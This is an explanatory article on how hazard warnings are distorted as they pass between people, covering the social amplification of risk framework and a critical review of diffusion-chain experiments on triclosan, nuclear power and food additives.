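# How warnings about hazards change as they are passed along, by people and by AI agents

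## How the passing on of risk messages is studied

Most people learn about most hazards secondhand. For example, a laboratory or an agency measures a hazard, a newspaper reports it, a reader mentions it to a colleague, and the colleague repeats it at home. Psychologists and risk analysts study which facts drop out of a warning as it is passed along, which claims are added, and whether the last people to hear it worry more or less than those who read the original. The same questions now apply to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks and exchange messages with other models or with people, because some of the messages they relay are warnings.

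A story about welders shows how a warning can change as it is passed on. In 1967 a circuit breaker exploded at the Bethlehem Steel works in Baltimore and hurt the eyes of a worker who was wearing contact lenses. According to the French sociologist Renard (1994), in *Entre faits divers et mythes*, the damage to his corneas came partly from the blast and partly from his keeping the lenses in for a long time afterwards, and he saw normally again within days. In the version that spread, there is no explosion, and a welder takes out his lenses after ordinary work, finds that they have stuck to his corneas, and goes blind. Reports of lenses that "fused" to the eye recurred for decades and contributed to workplace bans on contact lenses, according to the trade magazine Contact Lens Spectrum. The American Welding Society received such reports for many years, according to ISHN's *Welding and contact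 lens wear* (2018); in some, the cause was the heat of the arc, and in others its radiation. By June 1987 a safety alert had reached Israel's labour ministry, which asked the American workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, about it. OSHA (1987) wrote back about two cases of "blindness" and enclosed press releases from four organisations to dispel the rumour. Those correcting the story disagree about who was injured, as Renard describes a welder, while Contact Lens Spectrum has an early report about an electrical engineer at the same company.

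Because nobody recorded the tellings in between, comparing the first version with the last cannot show who left out the explosion, or whether one person changed the story a lot or twenty people each changed it a little. The sample is also biased, since folklorists collect the stories that grew and find little trace of warnings that shrank to nothing after a few tellings.

### Stations that strengthen or weaken a signal

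The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They wanted to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern and enormous costs. Experts commonly define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By that measure, Kasperson and colleagues judged the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to be small, because they thought the radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, and it led to stricter regulation of the nuclear industry and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

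Their framework borrows its central image from communications theory. A source sends a cluster of signals about a hazard to a "station", which may be a scientist, a public agency, a newspaper, a campaign group or a circle of friends. The station strengthens some signals, weakens others, adds or deletes a few, and sends a new cluster onward. People at a station take in only a fraction of what reaches them. They interpret that fraction with rules of thumb, attach values to it, compare their interpretation with their peers', and decide whether to tolerate the hazard or act against it. They can alter the message both when they receive it and when they recast it.

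The first station can be the expert. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, when the public was intensely worried about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. So from the start, politicians, journalists and the public heard about tainted water and food but not about exposure through the air. This could have happened without anyone saying anything false.

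In this literature, "amplification" covers both increases and decreases in perceived risk. Kasperson and colleagues call the decreases "attenuation", and their examples of hazards the public takes too lightly are indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and the carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter. Friends and co-workers can raise or lower perceived risk, because people use them to check their own impressions, but friends also tend to share a cultural outlook. In this account, four features of information influence amplification: its volume, how much it is disputed, how dramatic it is, and its symbolic associations, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy.

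The framework is hard to refute because it allows stations to strengthen or weaken a signal, so it fits both stories that grow and stories that fade. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaving later work to explain why the signal strengthens for some hazards and weakens for others.

They also denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. In their view, the public reaction to Three Mile Island brought in costs that the technical assessment had neglected, so amplification can correct an assessment that was too narrow. Experimenters use "distortion" only to mean a departure from an earlier message. Such a departure is often an error about the world, but not always, so a rise in alarm along a chain does not by itself show that the final alarm is excessive.

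### Dread

The kind of hazard may decide which way a warning changes. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes research on how people judge hazardous activities and technologies, and presents it as an aid to policy-making. In one survey from this research, experts, students and members of civic clubs rated thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities. Nuclear power was rated at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality.

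A dread risk is a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, use nuclear power as their high-dread topic and food additives as their low-dread one. Someone who worries about additives can read the label and buy something else, but a person living downwind of a damaged reactor has no similar way to avoid exposure. Jagiello and Hills note that people demand stricter regulation of high-dread hazards than of low-dread hazards with the same death toll.

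Dread differs from both the expected number of deaths and perceived risk. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed a well-known set of ratings that Slovic and two colleagues had collected. They found that ratings of perceived risk correlated with the expected number of deaths, but ratings of dread did not.

Low-dread topics can still cause alarm. Kapferer (1989) studied the spread and effects of a leaflet that Europeans handed to one another for more than ten years, which accused ten well-known food brands of being toxic and causing cancer. Unlike the welders' story, the leaflet could be photocopied, so we can learn little from its survival about how people would have retold the warning in their own words.

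### The diffusion chain

A diffusion chain, also called a transmission chain, gives experimenters a record of every telling, so they can see how the wording changes. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in work published in 1932, in which a Native American story gradually came to fit the cultural expectations of his British participants. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier were, by their own account, the first to use it on risk information, in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), where the hazard was the antibacterial agent triclosan.

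Experimenters have a chain of eight or ten people pass on a message about a hazard. Each participant first answers a question about how dangerous the hazard seems. The first person then reads the original source, typically a handful of articles that describe both harms and benefits, and passes on a message to the second. The second person sees only that message, not the articles, and produces a new version for the third, and so on down the chain. After passing the message on, each participant answers the question about danger again. Experimenters run several chains from the same source because one eccentric participant may strongly affect the result of a single chain.

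Studies differ in how people pass on the message. Moussaïd and colleagues put two people at a time in a room and let them talk for as long as they liked, so the listener could ask questions. Jagiello and Hills had participants write their messages. In a variation called re-exposure, someone late in the chain receives the original source along with the previous person's message, which tests whether seeing the source reverses changes to the message.

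The chain design isolates the effect of repeated passing. Every participant after the first receives one message and writes one, and both are recorded, so the experimenter can identify the position at which each change occurred. However, the messages within a chain are not statistically independent. The sixth person's message depends on what the first five wrote, so seven chains of eight people are in some respects closer to seven observations than to fifty-six.

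People usually hear about a hazard from several others, who may contradict one another, and some look it up. In a simple chain, each person has only one source, which almost entirely removes two of Kasperson and colleagues' four features, volume and dispute. Moussaïd and colleagues leave open what happens in networks where some people have very many contacts.

Participants also have to pass the message on, whereas outside the laboratory a person who finds a warning dull or implausible can keep quiet. It isn't clear which way this difference biases the results. Chain experiments may understate the growth of alarm if people normally repeat only frightening news, or overstate it if they mostly keep doubtful scares to themselves.

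### Counting what changes

Coders classify the statements in the collected messages by hand. Jagiello and Hills adapted their coding rules from the triclosan study. A statement about nuclear power counts as negative if it mentions a harm, alludes to past danger ("Remember Chernobyl?"), reports that others are avoiding the risk, or gives a personal judgement that nuclear power is dangerous. It counts as positive if it mentions a benefit, a safeguard, a reassuring anecdote or a favourable judgement. The triclosan coders marked everything else as neutral.

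The table applies these rules to a message of ten statements. The message and its retelling are invented, but most of the facts in the message come from the articles that Jagiello and Hills gave their participants.

| Message from position 1 | Code | What position 2 passes on |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat. | neutral | nothing |
| Nuclear plants supply about 15% of the world's electricity. | neutral | the same |
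| They emit no greenhouse gases. | positive | the same |
| An average plant pays about $16 million a year in state and local taxes. | positive | nothing |
| The government regulates the disposal of waste. | positive | the same |
| Outside the areas that Fukushima hit hardest, experts expect no observable rise in cancer. | positive | nothing |
| Waste can stay radioactive for thousands of years. | negative | the same |
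| Storage sites could leak into groundwater. | negative | nothing |
| More than 100,000 people had to move after Chernobyl. | negative | "Chernobyl killed more than 100,000 people." |
| In the areas that Fukushima hit hardest, girls who were infants at the time face a 70% higher risk of thyroid cancer. | negative | "Girls near Fukushima have a 70% chance of thyroid cancer." |
| (no such statement) | | "Germany has given up nuclear power." (negative) |

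The main measure of tone is the negativity share, which the triclosan study calls the message signal. Write n⁻ for the number of negative statements and n⁺ for the number of positive ones:

$$\text{negativity share} = \frac{n^-}{n^- + n^+}$$

The share of negative statements excludes neutral ones. The first message has four negative and four positive statements, so its share is 4/8, or 0.50. The second has four negative and two positive statements, so its share is 4/6, or 0.67. The message has become more negative because two positive statements disappeared, while the number of negative ones stayed the same. In longer chains, the share can rise even as negative statements disappear, if positive ones disappear faster.

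Three further measures track individual statements from one message to the next. A death is a statement that is left out, as four of the ten are here. A distortion is a statement that is kept but altered, as two of the remaining six are. A birth is a statement that was absent from the message received. The only birth here is the line about Germany, which is true. These measures compare a message with the one before it, so a birth may well add correct information from the participant's own memory.

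A small misreading can distort a warning. In 1980, police in New Jersey seized LSD blotter paper with pictures of Mickey Mouse on it and warned in a circular that children might mistake such pictures for transfer tattoos. According to Renard, some readers went from the correct idea that the drug's packaging resembled children's tattoos to the false idea that children's tattoos contained the drug. Leaflets repeating the false claim were circulating in France in 1988 and again in 1991, by which time the claim also mentioned strychnine.

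The negativity share gives every negative statement the same weight, however severe, so "more than 100,000 people had to move" and "killed more than 100,000 people" each count once. It also becomes coarser as messages get shorter. If only three coded statements remain, the share can take just four values, and losing one reassuring remark can move it from two thirds to one.

Researchers have to measure concern by asking participants, because it cannot be coded from a text. Moussaïd and colleagues asked people to put a tick on a line that ran from "Not dangerous at all" to "Extremely dangerous". Hardly anyone had heard of triclosan beforehand, so the first tick was for chemicals in food and cosmetics in general and the second was for triclosan. The difference between the ticks may therefore reflect the change of subject as well as a change of mind. Jagiello and Hills avoided this problem by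 choosing familiar topics. Their participants used a slider to rate how dangerous they thought nuclear power or food additives were, at the start and at the end, and the change in concern is the second score minus the first. In both studies, participants gave the second rating after passing the message on, so it may include some effect of having just explained the danger to somebody else.

### Accuracy, balance and concern

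A message's factual accuracy, its balance of good and bad, and the reader's concern can each change independently. A message can become less accurate without becoming more alarming, and a more alarming message does not necessarily make readers more concerned.

Fact-checking a message sentence by sentence does not restore what earlier people left out. If someone corrected the two distorted statements in the example, giving the number of people displaced by Chernobyl as 100,000 and describing the 70% as a relative increase, the message would be accurate but its negativity share would still be 0.67. Similarly, in the dread study, re-exposure reduced distortion but had no detectable effect on the negativity share. If the next person repeated only the true negative statements, every sentence would be accurate, but the share would be 1.

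Readers' concern can change even when a message's accuracy and balance do not. In the article that Jagiello and Hills used, the 70% figure for thyroid cancer corresponds to a rise in lifetime risk from 0.75% to 1.25%. Both wordings are accurate, allowing for rounding, and each counts as one negative statement, but readers probably wouldn't find them equally frightening. Readers also differ in how worried they are to begin with. Someone whose slider is already near the top of the scale has almost no room to move it higher, however bleak the message.

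## The triclosan experiment

Manufacturers have put the antibacterial agent triclosan in soap, toothpaste and cosmetics. Its risks were in dispute, so anyone describing it was likely to convey a judgement along with the facts. Moussaïd and colleagues wanted to know which of the two survives better as a message is passed along repeatedly. They concluded that the facts decay while the impression of danger persists, but their recordings support the first claim much better than the second.

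### From six articles to a chain of conversations

The experiment took place in April 2013 and used fifteen chains. Moussaïd and colleagues invited twelve people to each session, but some did not turn up, so the chains had between seven and twelve members. The analysis covers the first ten positions, but only ten of the fifteen chains had that many members.

The first participant in each chain had three minutes to read each of six articles on a screen. The researchers had picked the articles from the first page of Google results for "Triclosan" because people were likely to come across them in everyday life. After the reading, the researchers shut down the computer and brought in the second participant, so the first had to speak from memory. Everyone received 15 euros, no matter how accurately they passed the message on.

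The researchers transcribed the conversations and coded them separately for content and tone. For content, they listed all 61 pieces of information that came up in any of the chains, including side effects, products that contain triclosan, and personal anecdotes. They then tracked each one from conversation to conversation. For tone, two coders classified each sentence spoken by the better-informed person, and the researchers averaged the results.

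### How the facts disappeared

In one chain, which Moussaïd and colleagues present as typical, the first participant mentioned 30 pieces of information and the second repeated 13 of them. By the end of the chain, only three of the original 30 were left, all distorted. People along the way had added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end.

Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start. After the first two positions, a piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing each time someone passed the message on. At that rate, a piece that reached position 3 would have about a one-in-five chance of reaching position 10 (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The chances of someone adding new information or distorting existing information stayed roughly constant along the chain.

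The topic made no significant difference to any of these probabilities. Side effects were no more likely to be passed on than anecdotes or lists of products, which is surprising if frightening facts are easier to remember or more tempting to repeat.

The chains also grew less alike. The researchers compared messages at the same position in two chains and calculated the proportion of information in one that was missing from the other. This proportion already averaged 0.53 at position 1, although all the first participants had read the same articles, and it rose to 0.87 by position 10. One chain had come to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and another on environmental damage.

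However, short messages overlap less than long ones even if people choose their contents at random. In the typical chain, the first message contained 30 items from the list of 61 and the last contained five. If two people each pick 30 items at random from the list, on average 51% of one person's items will be missing from the other's selection. If they each pick five, the average is 92%. These results are close to the 0.53 and 0.87 that Moussaïd and colleagues found. Random forgetting could therefore explain most of the divergence, even if no group steered the conversation towards its own favourite worry.

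### How the tone changed

Moussaïd and colleagues fitted curves to the number of sentences of each kind. The table gives the values of those curves, with position 1 set to 100. The last column, calculated from the same curves, shows how the ratio of negative to positive sentences changed.

| Position | Positive sentences | Negative sentences | All sentences | Ratio of negative to positive (position 1 = 1) |
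|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 51 | 65 | 67 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 35 | 51 | 53 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 21 | 37 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 24 | 27 | 2.2 |

The negativity share rose because positive sentences disappeared faster than negative ones. The number of negative sentences fell about as fast as the conversation as a whole shrank. According to these curves, negative sentences made up a slightly smaller part of what people said at position 10 than at position 1, while the positive part shrank by more than half and the neutral part grew to fill the difference. Listeners late in the chain were therefore mainly missing reassurance.

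This may be why the tone changed even though the topic of a piece of information didn't affect whether it survived. A speaker can leave out that regulators have a product under control and still mention every side effect.

The researchers also looked at how each participant changed the balance of the message. For example, someone who hears four negative and four positive statements, and passes on three negative ones and one positive one, has kept 75% of the negative statements and 25% of the positive ones. On average, participants kept a larger share of the negative statements, and most made the message more alarming. Some made it less alarming, and others left the balance about the same.

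### A source that was already negative

The description of a video by Gaissmaier, one of the experiment's three authors, says that the first person in the chain receives a "balanced overview". The six articles came from Wikipedia, the German news magazine Focus Online, Germany's environment agency, a cosmetics trade association, Greenpeace and a Canadian environmental group. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues used the same articles in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (2020). They classed 36% of the sentences as negative, 9% as positive and 55% as neutral, and reported a negativity share of 0.81. Moussaïd and Gaissmaier also co-wrote that paper, which describes the message of the articles as "overall rather concerning".

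The 2015 paper makes the more modest claim that the articles were representative of what people would find in an everyday setting. That may well be true, but representative search results need not be balanced.

These chains grew more negative, but they started from articles that already contained about four negative sentences for every positive one. The negative share therefore started near 0.81 and had little room to rise. The slant of the source cannot fully explain the increase, though, because Jagiello and Hills started from balanced information and their chains also grew more negative.

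The table above starts with what the first participant said, so it leaves out the step from the articles to the first retelling. Popovic and colleagues studied only that step, by having people read the articles and write a message for someone else. In the group that was not put under stress, 43% of the sentences were negative and 13% were positive, which is a negativity share of about 0.77, slightly below that of the articles. So people who had read the articles did not make the balance more negative in that study. The rise in the 2015 study came from people who were repeating what someone had told them.

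### The claim that perceptions travel better than facts

Moussaïd and colleagues argue that the perception of risk passes along the chain "with higher fidelity" than the content. Their explanation is that speakers bend the message towards what they already think, and listeners adjust their opinion to the tone of what they hear, so a listener can pick up the speaker's worry without learning the facts that caused it.

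Speakers who rated triclosan as more dangerous tended to keep more of the negative statements relative to the positive ones. The correlation was weak (0.25) and accounts for about 6% of the differences between participants. Because they gave the rating after the conversation, what they said could have influenced their rating instead. Popovic and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a rating before people read the articles. They found a correlation of 0.29 between that rating and the tone of the message people later wrote, so prior opinions probably have some effect.

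For the listeners, the researchers compared the gap between the message's negativity share and the listener's first danger rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) with how far that rating then moved. The correlation was 0.55, which seems much stronger.

But some of that correlation is built into the calculation, because both quantities subtract the listener's first rating. A listener who starts with a very high rating will tend to give a lower one afterwards, and will also tend to hear a message that is milder than their first rating. If the first rating, the second rating and the tone of the message were all unrelated and varied by the same amount, the correlation would still be 0.5. A person's two ratings are probably related, which lowers the correlation expected by chance. So the tone probably did influence listeners, but the 0.55 overstates the evidence for it.

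The two kinds of fidelity also can't be compared on a common scale, because Moussaïd and colleagues counted how many pieces of information survived but did not report how closely each person's rating matched the previous person's. The two parts of their explanation also conflict. If every speaker bends the message towards a personal opinion, each one also overwrites part of the previous speaker's opinion, and what lasts is whatever most people in the chain believed beforehand. The researchers come close to saying this in their discussion section, where they conclude that the original message ends up with a negligible effect on what people think. That conclusion differs from the claim that one person's perception is passed faithfully to the next.

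### Did people become more worried along the chain?

The Max Planck Society's press release, which PsyPost republished as *Risk perception* (2015), described "an increasingly alarmist perception of potential risks". Moussaïd and colleagues coded accuracy and tone separately, and they do not report that the distorted statements were more alarming. Popular Science's *Learning About Health On Social Media Makes Risks Seem Riskier* nevertheless said that the inaccurate statements pointed to a much higher risk than the original articles did. Its title also refers to social media, although the participants talked face to face.

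The paper does not test whether people at position 10 considered triclosan more dangerous than people at position 1 did. It does show how individual ratings changed, and those changes do not look like growing alarm. By the researchers' fitted line, a listener's rating rose only if the negativity share of the message exceeded the listener's first rating by more than about 0.31. The average first rating was 0.65, so the average participant would have become more worried only if the message had a share above about 0.96. A message with the same share as the articles would have lowered that participant's rating by about 0.07.

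This apparent drop probably arose largely because the first rating was about chemicals in general and the second was about triclosan. When Popovic and colleagues asked about triclosan itself before the reading, average concern was only about 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, and among the unstressed participants it rose by 23 points after they read the articles. The choice of baseline can determine whether concern appears to go up or down, but neither baseline can be used to tell whether the tenth person was more worried than the first.

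The chains may instead have drifted apart, with some becoming calmer and others more fearful. The information in them did diverge. Moussaïd and colleagues mention large fluctuations in tone and ratings within and between chains, which made it difficult to analyse the amplification in a controlled way. They therefore used computer simulations, and the claim in their abstract that small biases become more extreme is based on those simulations.

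### Would more concern have been a mistake?

Moussaïd and colleagues say their results help explain "often unnecessary fears and anxieties". But calling a fear unnecessary requires knowing how dangerous the thing is, and regulators and scientists were still arguing about how dangerous triclosan was.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been reviewing antiseptic ingredients since 1974. In November 2013 a court approved a settlement between the agency and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, on completing the triclosan rules. The agency published a proposal the next month, eight months after the experiment. Its final rule, *Safety and Effectiveness of Consumer Antiseptics* (2016), ended the general permission to use triclosan and 18 other ingredients in antibacterial hand and body washes from September 2017. After that, a company would need new-drug approval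 to sell a wash containing any of them.

The FDA found that nobody had shown these washes to be better than plain soap and water at preventing infection, and that there was too little data to establish that using them every day for years was safe. It did not find that triclosan harms people. New studies suggested that more of the ingredients entered the body than scientists had assumed, and that widespread use might encourage resistant bacteria. For triclosan, the missing evidence included studies of skin cancer, effects on hormones, and the substances that form when light breaks triclosan down on the skin. One commenter argued that existing studies already showed it was safe, but the agency disagreed. The agency estimated that the rule would reduce exposure to the ingredients by 2.2 million pounds a year, but it could not estimate how much this would improve health.

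In making the rule, the agency reasoned that even a possible risk is hard to justify if a product has no proven benefit. A participant who left the laboratory in 2013 thinking antibacterial soap might be harmful and probably wasn't worth using would have been close to the agency's later position. The rule gives less support to a participant who left worried about toothpaste, because it covers only products people use with water to wash their hands or bodies.

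More than 200 scientists and medical professionals signed *The Florence Statement on Triclosan and Triclocarban* (2017), which describes both chemicals as persistent in the environment, disruptive to hormones and toxic to aquatic life. The signers thought the FDA had taken far too long and that its rule was too narrow.

The European Union still allows triclosan in the kind of soap that prompted the American rule. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/996* (2024) restricted several cosmetic ingredients that may disrupt hormones. The current list of permitted preservatives, *Cosmetic Products Regulation, Annex V*, published by the EU's chemicals agency (ECHA), allows up to 0.3% triclosan in toothpaste, except toothpaste for children under three. According to *Reminder* (2025), from the trade news site CosmeticOBS, the same limit has applied to hand soaps and shower gels since 31 October 2025.

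When two regulators disagree like this, no point on the rating line can be used as the correct answer. Individual statements are easier to check. Scientific American's *In a Lather Over Triclosan?* criticised the publicity for a study that linked triclosan to cancer. One of the study's authors said they were not claiming that triclosan causes cancer, but the press release had given that impression, and the difference between causing tumours and promoting them had been lost. A reader of that coverage could have come away with a false belief about cancer but a reasonable level of concern about triclosan.

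## The experiment on nuclear power and food additives

Unlike the triclosan study, the experiment by Jagiello and Hills started from balanced articles. It compared nuclear power, a high-dread topic, with food additives, a low-dread one. It also tested whether reintroducing the original articles would undo the changes earlier retellings had made to the message.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that messages about nuclear power became more negative as people passed them on. It gives much weaker evidence that dread speeds up this change or that the original facts cannot reverse it.

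### Fourteen chains, each with a fork

The 154 participants were mostly in their early twenties. Jagiello and Hills recruited them through social media groups and public places connected with the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg, and offered them the chance to win a £20 voucher. They took part in an online survey, which assigned them at random to one of the two topics, each with seven chains.

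The first person in a chain read four articles from sources such as the BBC, the Daily Mail and National Geographic. Each of the two sets of articles was roughly 1,500 words long and took just under nine minutes to read. Each set contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements, so the negativity share of the source was 0.50.

Each chain began as a single line of five people. The fifth person's message then went to two people, who both held position 6. One saw only the message, and the other also saw the four articles that the first person had read. On each of these two separate branches, the sixth person wrote a new message for a seventh, who wrote one for an eighth. Each chain therefore had eleven people, five before the fork and three on each branch, and there were 154 people in all.

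Both people at position 6 started from the same message, but only one of them also saw the articles. This was the only planned difference between them. The seventh and eighth people on both branches received only the message from the person before them.

An experimenter who knew the hypothesis coded all the messages, and five helpers who did not know the hypothesis coded them again. The two sets of codes agreed very closely, so the experimenter's expectations probably had little influence on the counts.

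### How the messages changed

The table compares the two topics, averaged over all positions. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the topic made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Nuclear power | Food additives | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rate | 45% | 37% | 0.115 |
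| Death rate | 37% | 35% | 0.807 |
| Distortion rate | 43% | 46% | 0.561 |
| Negativity share | 74% | 65% | 0.001 |

People dropped, added and altered statements at similar rates for both topics. If they dropped 37% of the statements about nuclear power at every step, only about one in six statements from the first message would survive to position 5 (0.63⁴ ≈ 0.16). People also added many statements that were not in the message they had just read. This is easier with a topic like nuclear power, because most people have heard of Chernobyl.

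Jagiello and Hills did not report separate rates at which positive and negative statements were added and dropped, so it is unclear whether the nuclear messages became more negative because people dropped reassuring statements, as in the triclosan chains, or because they added frightening things they already knew.

In the nuclear chains, the negativity share rose significantly along both branches (p = 0.001 for each). The two results are not independent, because the branches share the first five of their eight positions. With both topics combined, messages from position 5 onwards were more negative than those from positions 1 to 4 (p = 0.038).

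The additive chains showed no significant change from position to position (p = 0.233 on the branch with the articles and 0.217 on the other). But their messages were 65% negative on average, while the articles were only 50% negative. The test compared the positions only with one another, so it would have missed a shift between the articles and the first message.

### Did dread speed up the change?

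The experiment does not show that negativity increased faster in the nuclear chains than in the additive chains. The direct test is the interaction between topic and position, which checks whether the negativity share changed differently along the two sets of chains, and its p-value was 0.622. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity increases faster for high-dread topics, based on a significant rise in the nuclear chains and no significant rise in the additive chains. However, one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that the two differ.

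The rise was significant in the nuclear power chains but not in the additive chains, even though the two patterns were not detectably different. If the published statistics are correct, these results are consistent only if the additive messages varied considerably more from chain to chain. The same average rise is harder to detect in seven chains when they differ more from one another.

The messages about nuclear power were more negative on average, but that gap could have been there from the first message. It is also fairly small. In a message with 20 positive and negative statements in total, shares of 74% and 65% would mean about 15 negative statements for nuclear power and 13 for additives. *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation* (Hills, 2018) nevertheless described the amplification as "substantially larger" for nuclear power.

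Even the p-value for this gap overstates the evidence, because the test treated the 154 messages as independent when they were not. A safer analysis would calculate one average for each chain and compare the seven nuclear averages with the seven for additives.

If the gap is real, dread may not be the cause. Jagiello and Hills acknowledge that the two topics differ in many other ways. They measured dread with a single question about concern, which differed between the topics. Participants in the nuclear chains imagined a new power plant near their home, while those in the additive chains imagined reading that the amount of additives in the country's food had increased. The plant may be more worrying because it is nearby, although the researchers point out that food is close to people too. Average concern was 48 out of 100 for the plant and 36 for the additives, so even the high-dread topic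 scored slightly below the midpoint. The researchers did not ask participants whether they saw either hazard as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary or catastrophic.

The articles also differed, even though the numbers of positive and negative statements matched. Much of the good news about nuclear power consisted of economic figures, such as the $1.04 that a local community gains for every dollar a plant spends. The bad news included a pine forest that turned red and died after Chernobyl, and small cysts or nodules in the thyroids of about 35% of the children examined after Fukushima. The reassurance about additives was livelier, with examples such as vitamin C having an E number (the European code for an additive) and apples containing cyanide. People might forget a plant's economic output sooner than a dead forest even if they didn't particularly dread nuclear power.

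Another problem is that people had been talking about both topics long before the experiment, so some of the amplification may already have happened and shaped participants' views. Jagiello and Hills therefore suggest repeating the study with invented hazards that differ in how much dread they provoke.

### How people's concern changed

The average participant's rating of the danger rose by 13 points on the 100-point scale. It rose significantly for both topics, and the increases were not detectably different (p = 0.806). This is a little surprising, since the nuclear messages were more negative. Participants who were already worried changed their ratings less, which may have made the increase for nuclear power smaller.

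The experiment had no comparison group that gave both ratings without reading about the hazard, so some of the 13 points could come from answering the same question twice. Jagiello and Hills also did not test whether concern increased more at position 8 than at position 2. They found that individuals became more worried after taking part, which is compatible with each new person becoming worried to about the same degree.

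People who received more negative messages tended to become more worried, which suggests that the content of the message did matter. The link was weaker among people who said they knew more about the topic. The correlation between the negativity of the message and the change in concern was 0.54 in the third of participants with the lowest self-rated knowledge, 0.41 in the middle third and 0.34 in the top third.

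Jagiello and Hills compare this to inoculation, in which people who have already heard the arguments on both sides are harder to sway with a one-sided message. But few people in the top third were experts. It included anyone who rated their knowledge at 39 out of 100 or higher, and the questionnaire described a score just below 40 as having followed the news coverage. The effect of knowledge was also only just significant (p = 0.046), so it would be unwise to base a communication campaign on it.

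Several of the published statistics do not agree with one another:

- The p-value for the difference in negativity share between the topics should be about 0.004, going by the test statistic, and not 0.001.
- The p-value for the interaction should be about 0.79 instead of 0.622.
- The analysis of changes in concern should account for about 51% of the variation between people, but the paper gives 27%.
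- The standard errors in that analysis are identical to those in the analysis of message negativity, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

None of these errors reverses a conclusion, and the corrected interaction gives even less reason to think that dread speeds up the change. But they are a reason not to rely on any result that is barely significant.

### What changed when people read the articles again

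Re-exposure reduced distortion of the facts. At position 6, the person given the articles distorted 20% of the statements, while the person without them distorted 61% (p = 0.003). The birth rate was 78% with the articles and 41% without them, although the paper gives no significance test for that difference. Re-exposure had no detectable effect on the death rate.

Many of the new statements presumably came from the articles, in which case the message regained facts that earlier participants had dropped. The lower distortion rate means that people with the articles altered what they had received less often. The rate does not measure how many old errors they corrected, because the coders compared each message only with the one before it. If someone corrected a false statement, the coders could have counted the correction as a distortion.

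Jagiello and Hills conclude that re-exposure made the retelling more accurate. That is probably right, but comparing the messages directly with the articles would have provided better evidence. Even then, a message could match the articles and still contain a mistake. For instance, one of the nuclear articles gives the proportion of children with thyroid cysts or nodules as 35.3%, then quotes a doctor who puts it at 35.8%.

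The negativity share is harder to interpret. In the nuclear chains, it was higher in the messages written at position 6 than in those written at position 1, both with the articles (p = 0.004) and without them (p = 0.0001). It did not differ significantly between messages written with the articles and those written without them (p = 0.157). In the additive chains, there was no significant rise that the articles could have reversed.

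With only seven nuclear chains, a p-value of 0.157 does not establish that the articles had no effect. A calculation from the published statistics suggests that re-exposure undid, on average, about 30% of the rise in negativity between position 1 and position 6. However, the data are compatible with anything from re-exposure making the messages slightly more negative to it undoing about three quarters of the rise.

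The researchers' test treated the two people at position 6 in each chain as unrelated, although both had read the same message. A paired test would have been more sensitive because it would have removed the differences between chains from the comparison.

It is also a lot to expect the message to return to its level at position 1. The first person had only the articles to go on, while the sixth also had a message from somebody who, in the nuclear chains, had probably written mostly about dangers. Someone who gave the articles and the message equal weight would end up about halfway between them, and the sixth person could match the first only by ignoring the message they received. The failure to restore the original balance therefore shows that people took some notice of the message, though they may also have taken notice of the articles.

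Jagiello and Hills did not report a direct comparison of the two branches at position 8, so it is unclear from the experiment whether any benefit of the correction lasted through two more retellings.

### Why the articles did not restore the balance

Jagiello and Hills offer two explanations. The first is that a message becomes easier to understand and remember as people pass it on, because each person keeps the parts that are easiest to reproduce. By position 6, the message may be more memorable than the original articles.

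Hills extends this idea to information in general. People have to notice, understand and remember information before they can pass it on, and some is lost at each stage. He argues that people tend to keep information that is negative, fits what they already believe, comes from other people, or seems to help them predict things. A message that several people have passed along has gone through this selection several times, unlike an article written to be balanced.

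The other explanation is that people give more weight to a message from a peer. If the message is mostly about dangers, the reader may look through the articles for facts that confirm it and pass over the rest.

The birth rate fits the second explanation better. If the 78% is a share of the new message, most of what the re-exposed people wrote had not been in the message they received. They apparently took a lot from the articles, rather than just holding on to a memorable message, and still wrote something more negative than the first person had after reading the same articles.

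Checking where each statement came from would help to settle this. If the statements taken from the articles were mostly negative, the old message probably influenced what people selected. If they were balanced, the extra negativity must have come from that message or from people's own memories. Researchers could also give some people at position 6 the articles with a reassuring message. If peer messages guide what people select, this group should pick out more of the good news.

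Jagiello and Hills had also considered a more pessimistic possibility, that people who dread a hazard might see even a balanced account through "risk goggles" and treat it as more bad news. Re-exposure would then make the message more negative. The nuclear chains showed no sign of this. Messages written with the articles were, if anything, slightly less negative than the others.

### What the university told the press

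The University of Warwick's June 2018 press release, *Bad news becomes hysteria in crowds, new research shows*, went well beyond these results. It claimed that the original information had "virtually no effect" on people's increasingly negative outlook. It left out the finding that re-exposure had reduced distortion, and it did not mention the branch without the articles, which the researchers had compared with the re-exposed people.

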